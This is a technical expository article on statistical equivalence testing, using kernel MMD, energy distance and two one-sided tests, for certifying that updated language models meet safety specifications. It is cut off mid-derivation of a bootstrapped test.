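# Equivalence testing for certifying AI model behaviour against safety specifications

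## What it means to certify a model against a specification

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations differ by more than chance would explain. Researchers use such tests to compare outputs sampled from a language model with outputs from a reference, and flag the model if its outputs look different. Certification needs the opposite finding, that the model's outputs match a specification, which states how the model must behave. Equivalence testing is the branch of statistics used to establish such a match. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, trace it to drug research, where makers of a new, cheaper drug had to show that it worked about as well as an existing one.

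A developer might want to replace an approved version of a chatbot with an update. The developer collects a hundred replies from each version and runs a two-sample test. The test shows no significant difference, so the developer calls the update safe.

Model updates sometimes change more than their developers intend. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update was meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. Whether a two-sample test could have cleared such a snapshot for deployment depends on what the developer compares, what the specification requires, and what a result of "no significant difference" establishes.

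### Output distributions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and the software around it draws one. The output distribution is the full set of these probabilities, for a stated distribution of prompts and fixed sampling settings. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formalises this to check which model an outside provider is running. A prompt x comes from a prompt distribution π. The reference model draws its reply y from P(y | x), and the model under test draws its reply from Q(y | x). The auditor compares π(x)P(y | x) with π(x)Q(y | x).

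Nobody can write these distributions down in full, so an auditor can only work from samples. Llama 3, one of the models in that study, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the number of possible 250-token replies has over a thousand digits.

The definition includes the sampling settings because they change the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, for example, the software always picks the most probable next token. Two models can agree on every such token and still differ in how often they produce less probable ones, a difference users see when the software samples at random. Gao and colleagues criticise audits that rely on greedy decoding for this reason.

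The prompt distribution matters even more for safety, because any prompt with π(x) = 0 drops out of the comparison. If π contains only cooking questions, a model that explains how to make nerve gas and a model that refuses can have identical output distributions. Rare prompts nearly drop out too. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 100 requests has a 99% chance of containing none. A developer who claims that two models behave the same therefore needs to state which prompts and settings the claim covers.

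### Three forms of specification

The simplest specification for a two-sample test requires the model to behave like a *reference distribution* P, which the tester can sample from at will. P might come from an approved version of the model, a set of published weights, or the same online service a month earlier. An equality test, which starts from the assumption that P and the model's distribution Q are the same, fits only this kind of specification. The test does not assess whether P itself is safe. If the approved version gives a harmful reply to 1% of requests, a perfect copy does so too.

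A specification can instead set a *limit on the rate* of some output. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), who present *Lumos*, a programming language for writing such specifications, give the example that a response to prompts from a harm-eliciting distribution must be safe with probability at least 0.99. To check this, the tester draws independent prompts, counts the safe responses and computes a confidence interval for the true probability. Many different output distributions can satisfy the same limit. A terse model and a chatty model both comply if each gives harmful replies 0.5% of the time, although almost any equality test would tell them apart with a modest sample. A model can therefore fail an equality test and still comply with the rate limit. Passing the test shows compliance only if the reference model complies and the test bounds how much worse the new model could be. A later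 section derives that bound.

Published safety grades already use rate limits. The AILuminate benchmark, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, gives its top grade only to systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses. The lower grades compare a system's violations with those of a reference system. "Good" covers systems with between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, "Fair" begins above 1.5 times and "Poor" above three times. The "Good" range is a tolerance band around the reference, similar to an equivalence margin.

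Developers publish intended behaviour mostly as *written rules*. The best-known example is OpenAI's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec contains hard rules that no user or developer can override, defaults that they can, and short examples of compliant and non-compliant replies. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and a compliant assistant writes it without first asking the user to justify the venture ethically. OpenAI describes the document as partly a target and does not claim that its models already meet it.

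Replies must be judged against rules of this sort before any statistics can be computed. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used language models to help write 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. As the judge, they used GPT-5 Thinking, which reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. They take the median of five such scores and count a 6 or 7 as compliant. On this measure, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

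The judge's scoring in effect turns written rules into a rate, and a tester could set a limit on it. But the rate depends on the judge's errors and on the choice of prompts. Guo and Wolfe warn that their prompts are mostly simple everyday cases, not adversarial ones, and that the scores are not weighted by importance or real-world use. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan doubts that even a gap such as 95% versus 98% adherence necessarily means much.

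A developer may be able to certify an update without a judge by comparing it with a version that already passed, but only if the specification hasn't changed since then. OpenAI, for example, revised the Model Spec in August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should treat false premises in a question. A model that behaves exactly like a version approved before the revision will also repeat any failures that version has under the new clauses.

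### The terms of a test

Every test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a default claim that the tester rejects only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. For an equality test, the null hypothesis is P = Q. From the samples, the tester computes a p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one (Krishnamachari, 2026, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*). If the p-value is below a threshold α, usually 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. Otherwise, the outcome is a *non-rejection*.

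A *type I error* is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and α caps its probability. *Power* is the probability of rejection when a particular alternative is true, for example that the update gives harmful replies three times as often. A test is *consistent* if its power against every fixed alternative approaches 1 as the number of samples n grows. But at any given n, some alternatives are so close to P that the test rejects them hardly more often than it rejects P.

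The last term is the *margin*, the largest difference the tester will treat as negligible. It can apply to a distance between distributions (θ below) or to a score or rate (δ). The tester has to fix it before seeing the data, because otherwise anyone could widen it until the model passed.

In an equality test, a type I error means flagging a model that has not changed, which is a nuisance for the developer. The public cares about the type II error, passing a model that has changed for the worse, and the significance level α does not limit the probability of that error. A developer who reports having "tested at the 5% level" has therefore controlled only the risk of a false alarm.

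### Why a non-rejection does not establish equality

Suppose the approved version gives a harmful reply to 1% of requests and the updated version to 3%. The developer draws 100 independent replies from each, has a reliable judge label them, and tests whether the two rates are equal.

The difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99/100 + 0.03 × 0.97/100), or about 0.0197, so the true difference of 0.02 is only about one standard error. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which has a probability of about 17% under the usual normal approximation.

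Even 17% overstates the test's power, because the approximation is unreliable when the counts average only two harmful replies per hundred. Krishnamachari recommends Fisher's exact test when expected counts fall below five. This test takes the total number of harmful replies as given and computes how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the two models had the same harmful rate. With 100 replies from each model, it rejects at the 5% level if the approved version gives no harmful replies and the update gives at least six, or if the counts are one and at least eight, or two and at least ten, and so on. A model with a harmful rate of 3% gives six or more harmful replies in a hundred only about 8% of the time, and the approved version must give none in the same trial, which happens 37% of the time. Adding the probabilities of all such pairs gives a power of 3.4%.

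So the update with the tripled rate passes more than 96 times in 100, which is more often than it would pass if one update in twenty were rejected at random.

This experiment typically gives one harmful reply against three, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.62. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in the harmful rate runs from a fall of 1.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.9, so the data are compatible with both a safer update and a much more dangerous one. A hurried reader could mistake the large p-value for strong agreement, but it is, in Krishnamachari's words, "only an absence of evidence" against the null hypothesis.

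Small samples make passing easier, which gives developers an incentive to collect less data. With three replies from each model, Fisher's test cannot reject at the 5% level, because even the most extreme result, zero harmful replies against three out of three, has a p-value of 0.10. An update that answered every request harmfully would therefore pass. Reusing prompts causes a subtler problem, because replies to the same prompt are not independent observations of how the model behaves across all prompts. A tester who treats a hundred replies to ten prompts as a hundred independent observations will misjudge how much the data can show.

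A failure to reject equality is more informative when the sample is large enough to give the test high power. By the normal approximation, about 770 replies from each model would raise the power to detect a difference between harmful rates of 1% and 3% to 80%. But a tester can only compute power against a difference of some stated size, and choosing that size means choosing a margin. The test also still treats equality as the default, and an update that triples the harmful rate would pass one time in five. Since the test already depends on a margin, it is better to state it and control the error of certifying a model that lies outside it.

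### Why exact equality is almost always false

More data fixes the lack of power but creates the opposite problem, because a consistent test will eventually reject the null hypothesis P = Q if there is any difference, however small. Two versions of a model that differ in any way relevant to sampling will almost never have exactly the same output distribution. Even storing the same weights at lower numerical precision shifts the probabilities a little, and a developer normally ships an update in order to change something.

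The difference that a test of equal rates finds may be harmless. Say the approved version opens 50% of its replies with a greeting and the update 51%. With 100,000 replies from each model, the test rejects about 99% of the time. The difference is real, but no safety specification would mention it. With 100 replies from each, the test missed the tripled rate of harmful replies, so in both cases the result depended more on the sample size than on the danger.

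Liu and Gandy say that these two failings, low power in small samples and near-certain rejection in large ones, are why an ordinary test of equality cannot support a claim of equivalence. Researchers who evaluate language models run into the second. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough that even an effect far too small to matter would differ significantly from chance. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four of twelve models scored significantly differently in the two languages. The gaps were at most 4.8 percentage points, within a margin of 10 points either way that matched the width of the benchmark's difficulty bands. The paper calls these models "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

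That verdict is reasonable for puzzle scores. But with the same margin on harmful replies, a tester would accept a rise from 1% to 3%, or to 10%. The margin has to be based on how large a difference the specification allows. The natural fix is then to reverse the test, so that the null hypothesis is a difference of at least the margin, and the tester concludes that the models are close only if the data reject it.

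## How kernel and energy-distance tests work, and what their consistency guarantees

An equivalence test sets its margin on a distance between P and Q, and the tester must be able to estimate that distance from samples alone. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) and the *energy distance* can both be estimated this way. Statisticians developed them for ordinary equality tests, and much of their appeal is that these tests are consistent, meaning that they detect any difference between P and Q given enough data. The amount of data needed depends on the difference, which the tester doesn't know.

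### MMD as the largest difference in means

Suppose a function f assigns a number to every possible reply, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. If P and Q are the same, every such f has the same average under both. If they differ, at least one f has different averages, so a tester could measure the gap between P and Q by finding the function whose averages are furthest apart. But this search is useless on finite samples unless f is restricted, because a function that assigns 1 to the replies sampled from P and 0 to everything else would separate almost any two samples of long text, even if P and Q were the same.

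Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, restrict the search with a *kernel*, a function k(z, z′) that scores how similar two replies are. The allowed functions are weighted sums of similarities to particular replies, f(t) = a₁k(z₁, t) + a₂k(z₂, t) + …, together with the limits of such sums. The size of f is its norm, given by ‖f‖² = Σ aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ), and the functions with norm at most 1 form the *unit ball*. (Mathematicians call the whole space a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.) MMD is the largest difference in means within this ball:

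MMD(P, Q) = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of E f(X) − E f(Y), with X drawn from P and Y from Q.

Nobody has to carry out the search, because its answer has a simple form. The best function is proportional to E k(X, t) − E k(Y, t), the average similarity of a reply t to replies from P minus its average similarity to replies from Q. Gretton and colleagues call it the witness function. Substituting it into the definition gives a formula in kernel averages alone:

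MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where X and X′ are independent replies from P, and Y and Y′ are independent replies from Q. MMD is large when replies resemble others from the same model more than they resemble replies from the other one. To estimate it, the tester replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of sampled replies.

### A calculation by hand

Take three replies to the same request from an approved model and three from an update:

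| Approved version | Update |
|---|---|
| I can't help | I can help |
| I can't say | You can try |
| I won't help | I can try |

Let k be the fraction of the three word positions at which two replies match. The three pairs of approved replies have k values of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which average 5/9. The three pairs of replies from the update have values of 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, which also average 5/9. The nine pairs that combine an approved reply with one from the update average 8/27. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 5/9 + 5/9 − 2 × 8/27 = 14/27, or about 0.52.

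This estimate leaves out the similarity of each reply to itself, which makes it *unbiased*, meaning that over many repeated samples it averages to the true MMD². It can be negative when the true value is near zero. If the tester includes the self-pairs, which always score 1, the estimate rises to 22/27, or 0.81. That version is biased upwards but never negative.

The witness function indicates which replies contribute most to the difference. Estimated from these six replies, it is lowest at "You can try" (−0.67) and close to zero at "I can help" (−0.11). The kernel scores "I can help" as slightly more similar to the three refusals (5/9 on average) than to the other two replies from the update (1/2), because it differs from two of the refusals by only one word. The witness value at "I can help" is negative only because the average for the update includes the reply's similarity to itself. A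 kernel measures the kind of similarity its designer chooses, and the word overlap used here is a poor guide to safety.

### The permutation test

An estimate of 0.52 means little until the tester knows what values chance would produce if P and Q were equal. The *permutation test* finds out by shuffling the data. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, set out the procedure:

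1. Compute the statistic on the two samples as they came.
2. Pool all the replies, shuffle them, label the first n as coming from P and the rest as coming from Q, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times to learn how the statistic varies when the labels mean nothing.
4. Reject P = Q if the original value exceeds a threshold that only a share α of the shuffled values exceed.

There are 20 ways to divide the six replies above into two labelled groups of three. The original division and the same division with the labels swapped give the highest value, 14/27. The next highest is 9/27, the lowest is −6/27, and the average over all 20 is zero. Two of the 20 divisions reach the observed value, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and the test does not reject at the 5% level. With three replies per side, no data could give a p-value below 0.10, the same limit that applied to Fisher's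 exact test earlier. With four replies per side there are 70 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.03.

The shuffling works because, if P = Q, every way of assigning the labels was equally likely to produce the data. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives this exchangeability as the reason the test has exact level α. The guarantee holds at any sample size and for any kernel, provided the observations are independent. When the sample covers several prompts, each reply must be shuffled together with its prompt. A tester who can easily sample from the reference can instead repeatedly draw both samples from P and record the statistic each time, as Gao and colleagues do in their simulations. Shuffling avoids those extra draws but may reduce power.

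Both procedures reproduce how the statistic behaves when the two distributions are equal. An equivalence test requires knowing how it behaves when they differ by exactly the margin, which neither procedure shows, so a tester can't create one by keeping the shuffled values and accepting the model whenever the statistic is small.

### Energy distance is an MMD

Energy distance starts from distances between outputs instead of similarities. For outputs that are vectors, it is

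D(P, Q) = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|.

If the two models differ, one output from each will be further apart on average than two outputs from the same model. These average distances must be finite, which they always are when replies have limited length.

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed the two distances separately. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, showed that energy distance is a special case of MMD. Write ρ(z, z′) for the distance between two outputs, pick any fixed output z₀, and define the *distance-induced kernel*

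k(z, z′) = ½[ρ(z, z₀) + ρ(z′, z₀) − ρ(z, z′)].

With this kernel, the three averages in the formula for MMD² become:

- E k(X, X′) = E ρ(X, z₀) − ½E ρ(X, X′)
- E k(Y, Y′) = E ρ(Y, z₀) − ½E ρ(Y, Y′)
- 2E k(X, Y) = E ρ(X, z₀) + E ρ(Y, z₀) − E ρ(X, Y)

Adding the first two and subtracting the last cancels every term that contains z₀ and leaves E ρ(X, Y) − ½E ρ(X, X′) − ½E ρ(Y, Y′), which is half the energy distance D. So D = 2MMD², and a permutation test gives the same p-value with either statistic. Conversely, a kernel that distinguishes individual outputs defines a distance, ρ(z, z′) = k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′), whose energy distance is twice the MMD².

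The distance ρ must be of *negative type*, meaning that Σ aᵢaⱼρ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ 0 for any outputs zᵢ and any weights aᵢ that sum to zero. Straight-line distance qualifies, and so does the number of positions at which two replies differ. A custom distance for text may not qualify, in which case some pairs of distributions have a negative energy distance.

### When a distance of zero means equality

MMD is always zero when P = Q, but with some kernels it can also be zero when they differ. A kernel is *characteristic* if MMD = 0 only when P = Q. The Gaussian kernel exp(−|z − z′|²/γ²) is characteristic for vectors at any bandwidth γ, which sets how far apart two outputs can be and still count as similar. The linear kernel, which is the dot product of two vectors, is not characteristic, as Liu and Gandy note. Its MMD is the distance between the two means. A polynomial kernel of degree two also compares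 variances, but Gretton and colleagues point out that it cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance and differ in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy their tails are.

The matching condition for energy distance is *strong negative type*, under which D is strictly positive whenever P ≠ Q. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that a distance has strong negative type exactly when the kernel it induces is characteristic for the distributions whose energy distance exists. Euclidean distance has strong negative type. Squared Euclidean distance has negative type but not strong negative type, because the kernel it induces (with z₀ at the origin) is linear. A test that uses squared distances therefore compares only means.

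### What consistency guarantees at a fixed sample size

With a characteristic kernel, the permutation test is consistent against each fixed Q, but the sample size n needed to detect a difference depends on Q, and no single n is enough for every Q. Since the tester does not know Q, consistency does not show that the sample used was large enough.

Suppose the model under test behaves like P with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws its reply from another distribution R. A sample of n replies contains nothing from R with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nε. Such a sample is distributed exactly as if it came from P, so a test with level α rejects with probability at most α. The test's power is therefore at most α + nε. With 1,000 replies, ε = 1/100,000 and α = 5%, any two-sample test rejects at most 6% of the time, whatever its kernel. Gretton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody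 can guarantee a test's performance at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions, even if the test's error vanishes as the sample grows.

These tests can miss differences that are not confined to rare outputs. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) adds a sinusoidal ripple to a smooth density. As the ripple's frequency rises, MMD can become arbitrarily small, even though the kernel is characteristic and the ripple's height stays the same. The kernel averages over neighbouring outputs, so the peaks and troughs cancel. For any given sample size, there is a frequency at which the estimated MMD² is, with high probability, indistinguishable from zero. A very small MMD therefore does not imply that every event has nearly the same probability under the two distributions.

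### Why differences below 1/√n disappear

The size of the statistic under equality shows how small an MMD a test can miss. Consider the biased estimate with n replies per side. Of the n² pairs within each sample, n match a reply with itself. The average within a sample therefore has expectation (1/n)E k(X, X) + (1 − 1/n)E k(X, X′). If P = Q, then E k(X, Y) = E k(X, X′), and the expected value of the whole estimate is

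(2/n)[E k(X, X) − E k(X, X′)].

For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, this upward shift is at most 2/n. Leaving out the self-pairs removes the shift but not the random variation around it. By a limit theorem that Sejdinovic and colleagues state, when the two distributions are equal, n/2 times the biased estimate converges to a fixed distribution, that of a weighted sum of squared normal variables. The random variation is therefore also of order 1/n.

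For a difference to be distinguishable from sampling noise, the true MMD² must be at least comparable with 1/n, where n is the number of replies from each model, so the true MMD must be at least comparable with 1/√n. With 100 replies from each model, this threshold for the MMD is around 0.1, and detecting an MMD ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many replies. The constant multiplying 1/√n depends on the kernel and on P, the reference model's distribution of replies, and is smaller when that model nearly always gives the same reply.

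If an update replaces a share ε of the replies from P with replies from R, the MMD between P and the updated distribution is ε times the MMD between P and R. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, that is at most 1.41ε. Changing 1% of replies therefore gives an MMD of at most 0.014, well below 0.1, however different the new replies are. A developer with 100 varied replies per side should expect the test to miss such a change, which matters most when the new replies are harmful.

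### Choosing a kernel for text

The choice of kernel decides which differences count, and for text there are several candidates.

An *exact-match* kernel scores 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. Its MMD² is the sum of (P(y) − Q(y))² over all replies y, so it is zero only when P = Q. But long replies almost never repeat. If no reply occurs twice in the pooled sample, as with the six toy replies, the unbiased estimate is zero for the original labels and for every shuffle, so the p-value is 1. An update that answered every dangerous request would then pass the test against an approved version that refused them all, if both varied their wording.

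Gao and colleagues also consider an *all-substrings* kernel, which counts how often each run of tokens occurs in both replies. It too separates all distributions. A run of the maximum length L can only be a whole reply, so its mean count is the probability of that reply. Subtracting the contribution of those replies from the mean counts of runs one token shorter gives the probabilities of replies of that length, and so on down to the shortest. The kernel takes a lot of computation. A 50-token reply contains 1,275 runs, and although it shares all of them with itself, it shares few with a typical different reply. In a small sample, most of the runs that guarantee separation therefore rarely match.

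They prefer the *Hamming* kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. The toy calculation used a scaled version of it. Unrelated replies often agree at a few positions, so even a small sample contains some matches to compare. In their experiments, this kernel needed the fewest samples to detect common modifications. However, it is not characteristic, because it compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores how tokens combine.

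That omission can hide a dangerous change. Suppose a prompt asks the model to name a liquid and say whether it is safe to mix with bleach. The approved version answers "water: safe" half the time and "ammonia: dangerous" the other half. The update answers "water: dangerous" half the time and "ammonia: safe" the other half. Every word appears at every position as often as before, so the Hamming MMD is exactly zero. More data would not reveal the change, and an equivalence test based on this kernel would tend to certify the update.

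*Embedding* kernels turn each reply into a vector with a neural network, then apply a kernel for vectors, such as the Gaussian. Liu and Gandy state their equivalence tests for vectors and assume a characteristic kernel, so embeddings are the most direct way to apply those tests to text. The characteristic property then applies only to distributions of the vectors. If the network maps two different replies to the same vector, no kernel applied afterwards can distinguish them. If it places "take 5 mg" close to "take 50 mg", the test needs a large sample to detect a change from one to the other.

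Tests that use characteristic kernels still vary greatly in power. Sejdinovic and colleagues compared the Gaussian kernel with kernels induced by the distance |z − z′|^q on synthetic data, where q = 1 gives the usual energy distance. When the distributions differed in mean, the Gaussian kernel and q = 1 did about equally well, and larger exponents did better. When they differed in variance, the Gaussian kernel did much better than q = 1, though its advantage shrank in higher dimensions. For a rippled density, q = 1/3 gave almost no errors even at high frequencies, where q = 1 and the Gaussian kernel did far worse. All of these tests are consistent, so consistency doesn't help in choosing between them.

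Gao and colleagues multiply their text kernels by an indicator that is one when two replies answer the same prompt and zero otherwise. The resulting MMD², which they call the MMD, is the average of the MMD² values for each prompt. The indicator prevents the test from comparing replies to different prompts, such as a recipe and a poem, but it requires several replies to each prompt. In a sample of real user traffic where no prompt occurs twice, the kernel would be zero for every pair of replies.

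A crude kernel can be the best one for a safety specification. Gao and colleagues mention a kernel built from a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a reply passes an automated check, and regard its coarseness as a limitation because MMD can be zero while P and Q differ. If the verdict is whether a reply is harmful, the MMD is the absolute difference between the two harmful rates. This kernel ignores greetings, length and tone, which are also irrelevant to a specification that limits only the harmful rate. However, the test then depends entirely on the judge's verdicts, and someone has to say in advance what might go wrong, which a general two-sample test does not require.

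### Long outputs and many dimensions

Replies can run to hundreds of tokens, and embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Reddi and colleagues dispute the belief that kernel and distance tests cope well with such high-dimensional data. They trace this belief partly to confusing estimating MMD with testing whether it is zero. The error in an estimate of MMD² has a bound that does not depend on the number of dimensions d. But if the true MMD² shrinks as d grows, an equally accurate estimate is less useful for distinguishing it from zero.

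Reddi and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had not explained how they chose the differences their simulations were meant to detect. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and Q is the same distribution with a shifted mean. Gretton and colleagues shifted every coordinate by the same amount, so each added dimension brought more evidence of a difference, and power barely fell as d increased. Another paper from the same year shifted only one coordinate, and power fell quickly. Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and Q constant as d increases. This divergence is the average log of the ratio of the two probabilities, and it measures how much evidence each observation carries. Shifting a single coordinate by one unit keeps it constant, at ½ in any number of dimensions.

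Under that rule, MMD tests lost power as d grew, at every bandwidth they tried and in all of their examples: normal distributions with different means or different variances, and Laplace distributions with different means. The usual *median heuristic*, which sets γ to the median distance between observations, did best for the normal distributions with different means, but much larger bandwidths worked better for the Laplace distributions. For a normal distribution shifted by one unit, they calculate that MMD² with the median bandwidth is about 1/((d + 2)e), or 0.03 in 10 dimensions and 0.0004 in 1,000. If the bandwidth is too small, MMD² falls exponentially with d.

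The shrinking MMD² explains only part of the loss, because power depends on how large MMD² is relative to its own random variation. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites a 2015 finding that the power of the Gaussian kernel does not depend on the bandwidth once it exceeds the median distance, even though a wider bandwidth makes MMD² smaller. When the bandwidth is very wide, the statistic is close to a constant times the squared distance between the two sample means, and the permutation threshold is scaled by the same constant. When the two distributions are equal, that squared distance varies by about (2/n)√(2d). For this variation to be as small as the squared distance produced by a one-unit shift in a single coordinate, n must be about 9 in 10 dimensions and 89 in 1,000. The required sample size therefore grows with √d in this example, so the loss is real but much milder than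 one would expect from the hundredfold drop in MMD². Reddi and colleagues say that their work does not completely settle how these tests behave in high dimensions.

Gao and colleagues argue that language should cause less trouble because only a few tokens have much probability at any position. They also found that the Hamming test kept its power better than most alternatives as replies grew to 50 tokens. But the modifications in that experiment, such as lower numerical precision and watermarking, can alter the probabilities at every position, so a longer reply contains more evidence of a change. This is similar to shifting every coordinate in the earlier experiment. If an update makes a model give one wrong dose in an otherwise unchanged page of medical advice, the change is closer to a shift in a single coordinate, and each additional sentence that varies at random makes it harder to detect.

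## Tests that take a difference as the null hypothesis

Drug regulators needed a test of this kind decades before AI developers did. To get a generic drug approved, a manufacturer gives volunteers its own product and the original, measures how much of each reaches the blood, and must show that the two averages are close. Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud (2014), in *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies*, note that these studies usually have fewer than 60 subjects. With so few subjects, a test of equality can easily miss a real difference, as it did for the developer with a hundred replies per model.

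### The power approach and its replacement

For years the usual remedy was the *power approach*. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes and criticises it. The statistician tests the hypothesis of no difference at the 5% level. If the test does not reject that hypothesis, they estimate the test's power to detect a difference as large as the margin, and declare the drugs equivalent if that power is at least 80%. A developer uses this approach if they collect 770 replies from each model, enough for 80% power to detect a rise in harmful replies from 1% to 3%, and then report a non-significant result as a pass.

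Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, argued for the *two one-sided tests* procedure instead. Its null hypothesis is that the averages differ by at least δ in either direction. This is split into two tests, one with the null hypothesis that the true difference is −δ or lower, and the other that it is +δ or higher. An analyst declares equivalence only if both tests reject at level α. The same rule can be applied by checking that the ordinary 1 − 2α confidence interval for the difference, which is a 90% interval when α is 5%, lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

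Running two tests does not double the error rate, because the procedure declares equivalence only if both tests reject. If the true difference is exactly +δ, the second test rejects with probability at most α, so the probability of wrongly declaring equivalence is also at most α. A developer who cares only about a rise in harmful replies needs only the second test.

The two procedures can reach opposite verdicts. Schuirmann takes a margin of ±20 units and a study with 10 degrees of freedom, roughly what 12 volunteers provide. Suppose the observed difference is 10 units:

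| | Standard error of 6 | Standard error of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference ÷ standard error (equality test rejects above 2.23) | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| Estimated power at least 80% (needs a standard error of 6.44 or less) | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict of the power approach | Equivalent | Not shown |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.9 to 20.9 | 6.4 to 13.6 |
| Verdict of two one-sided tests | Not shown | Equivalent |

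The power approach passes the imprecise study, even though its data are compatible with a difference beyond the margin. The precise study shows that the difference is well inside the margin, but it fails because it has enough data to show that the difference isn't zero.

Schuirmann calculated that the power approach's maximum chance of wrongly declaring equivalence depends on the size of the study. Some users thought the chance was 5%, the level of the equality test, and others 20%, the complement of the required power. The maximum is 6% with 10 degrees of freedom, 10% with 40 and 12% with 100, and it approaches 20% as the study grows. Yet in a very precise study the procedure almost never declares equivalence when the true difference is 60% of the margin. The two one-sided tests keep the error rate at or below α for studies of any size.

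When the margin is only twice the standard error, the two one-sided tests declare equivalence less than a quarter of the time, even if the two drugs are identical. The statisticians Hauck and Anderson had proposed a more powerful test, whose p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests. Schuirmann objects that a study with one-sided p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, which could not rule out a large fall or a large rise, would then get a p-value of 0.04 and pass. "There is such a thing as an inadequate study," he writes, and such a study should have no chance of passing. Shen and colleagues still describe the two one-sided tests as the most common approach to bioequivalence.

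### From averages to distributions

A drug trial compares two averages, but a developer may want to compare everything a model says. The null hypothesis then uses a distance between the two output distributions:

H₀: MMD(P, Q) ≥ θ, against H₁: MMD(P, Q) < θ.

A distance can't be negative, so one test is enough. If the test rejects H₀, the developer certifies the model as equivalent to the reference within θ. Energy distance equals 2MMD² for the matching kernel, so the same tests apply to it with a margin of 2θ².

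In *Testing semiparametric model-equivalence hypotheses based on the characteristic function*, Chen, Meintanis and Zhu (2021) built a test of this form for vectors. They describe each distribution by its characteristic function, E exp(it·X), which determines the distribution. Their distance is the squared gap between the two characteristic functions, averaged over t with weights w(t). They do not call this average an MMD², but Liu and Gandy observe that it is one, with kernel C(z − z′), where C is the characteristic function of the weights. Normal weights give the Gaussian kernel.

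### The normal test

Liu and Gandy extend that test to samples of different sizes, which helps when replies from the reference model are cheaper to collect than replies from the model under test. Their version has three steps:

1. Draw n replies from the model under test and m from the reference, and compute the biased estimate of MMD².
2. Estimate the standard error of that estimate from how much it depends on each single reply (a method called the jackknife).
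3. Subtract θ² from the estimate and divide by the standard error. At α = 5%, certify the model if the result is below −1.645.

The developer certifies the model if the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is below θ². As the sample sizes grow, the probability of certifying a model tends to 1 if its true MMD is below θ, to α if it equals θ, and to 0 if it is above θ.

At realistic sample sizes, the test can certify too often when θ is small. Step 3 assumes that the estimate of MMD² is normally distributed around its true value. The estimate's variation has a normal part, of size about MMD/√n, and the skewed part of order 1/n described earlier. The normal part dominates in the limit if the distributions differ, but disappears if they are equal. For a model exactly at the margin, the estimate is therefore close to normal only if θ is much larger than 1/√n. Liu and Gandy add that the standard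 error can be too low. Sutherland and Deka (2019), in *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators*, criticise an earlier variance estimator for a related fault, a bias caused by dropping lower-order terms.

A simple kernel shows the problem. It scores 1 if both replies are refusals and 0 otherwise, so MMD is the gap between the two models' refusal rates. Suppose both models refuse about half of a set of borderline requests. With 5,000 replies from each, the gap has a standard error of 1 percentage point. Suppose also that the margin θ is 2 points and the observed gap is 0.9 points. The estimate of MMD² is then 0.81 squared points, with a standard error of about 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The developer computes 0.81 + 1.645 × 1.8 = 3.8, which is below θ² = 4, and certifies the model.

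The two one-sided tests would not certify it, because the 90% interval for the gap runs from −0.7 to 2.5 points. The normal test goes wrong because it calculates the standard error of the squared gap from the observed gap. This gives 1.8, but the standard error would be about 4 if the true gap were 2 points. A sample whose gap is small by chance therefore also gets a standard error that is too small.

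### The bootstrapped test

Liu and Gandy's second test avoids the normal approximation by using the geometry of MMD. A kernel represents each reply as a point in an abstract space and each distribution as the average of its points. Gretton and colleagues show that MMD is the straight-line distance between two such averages, so it obeys the triangle inequality. Write Pₘ and Qₙ for the samples. Going from Q to P by way of the two samples cannot be shorter than going directly:

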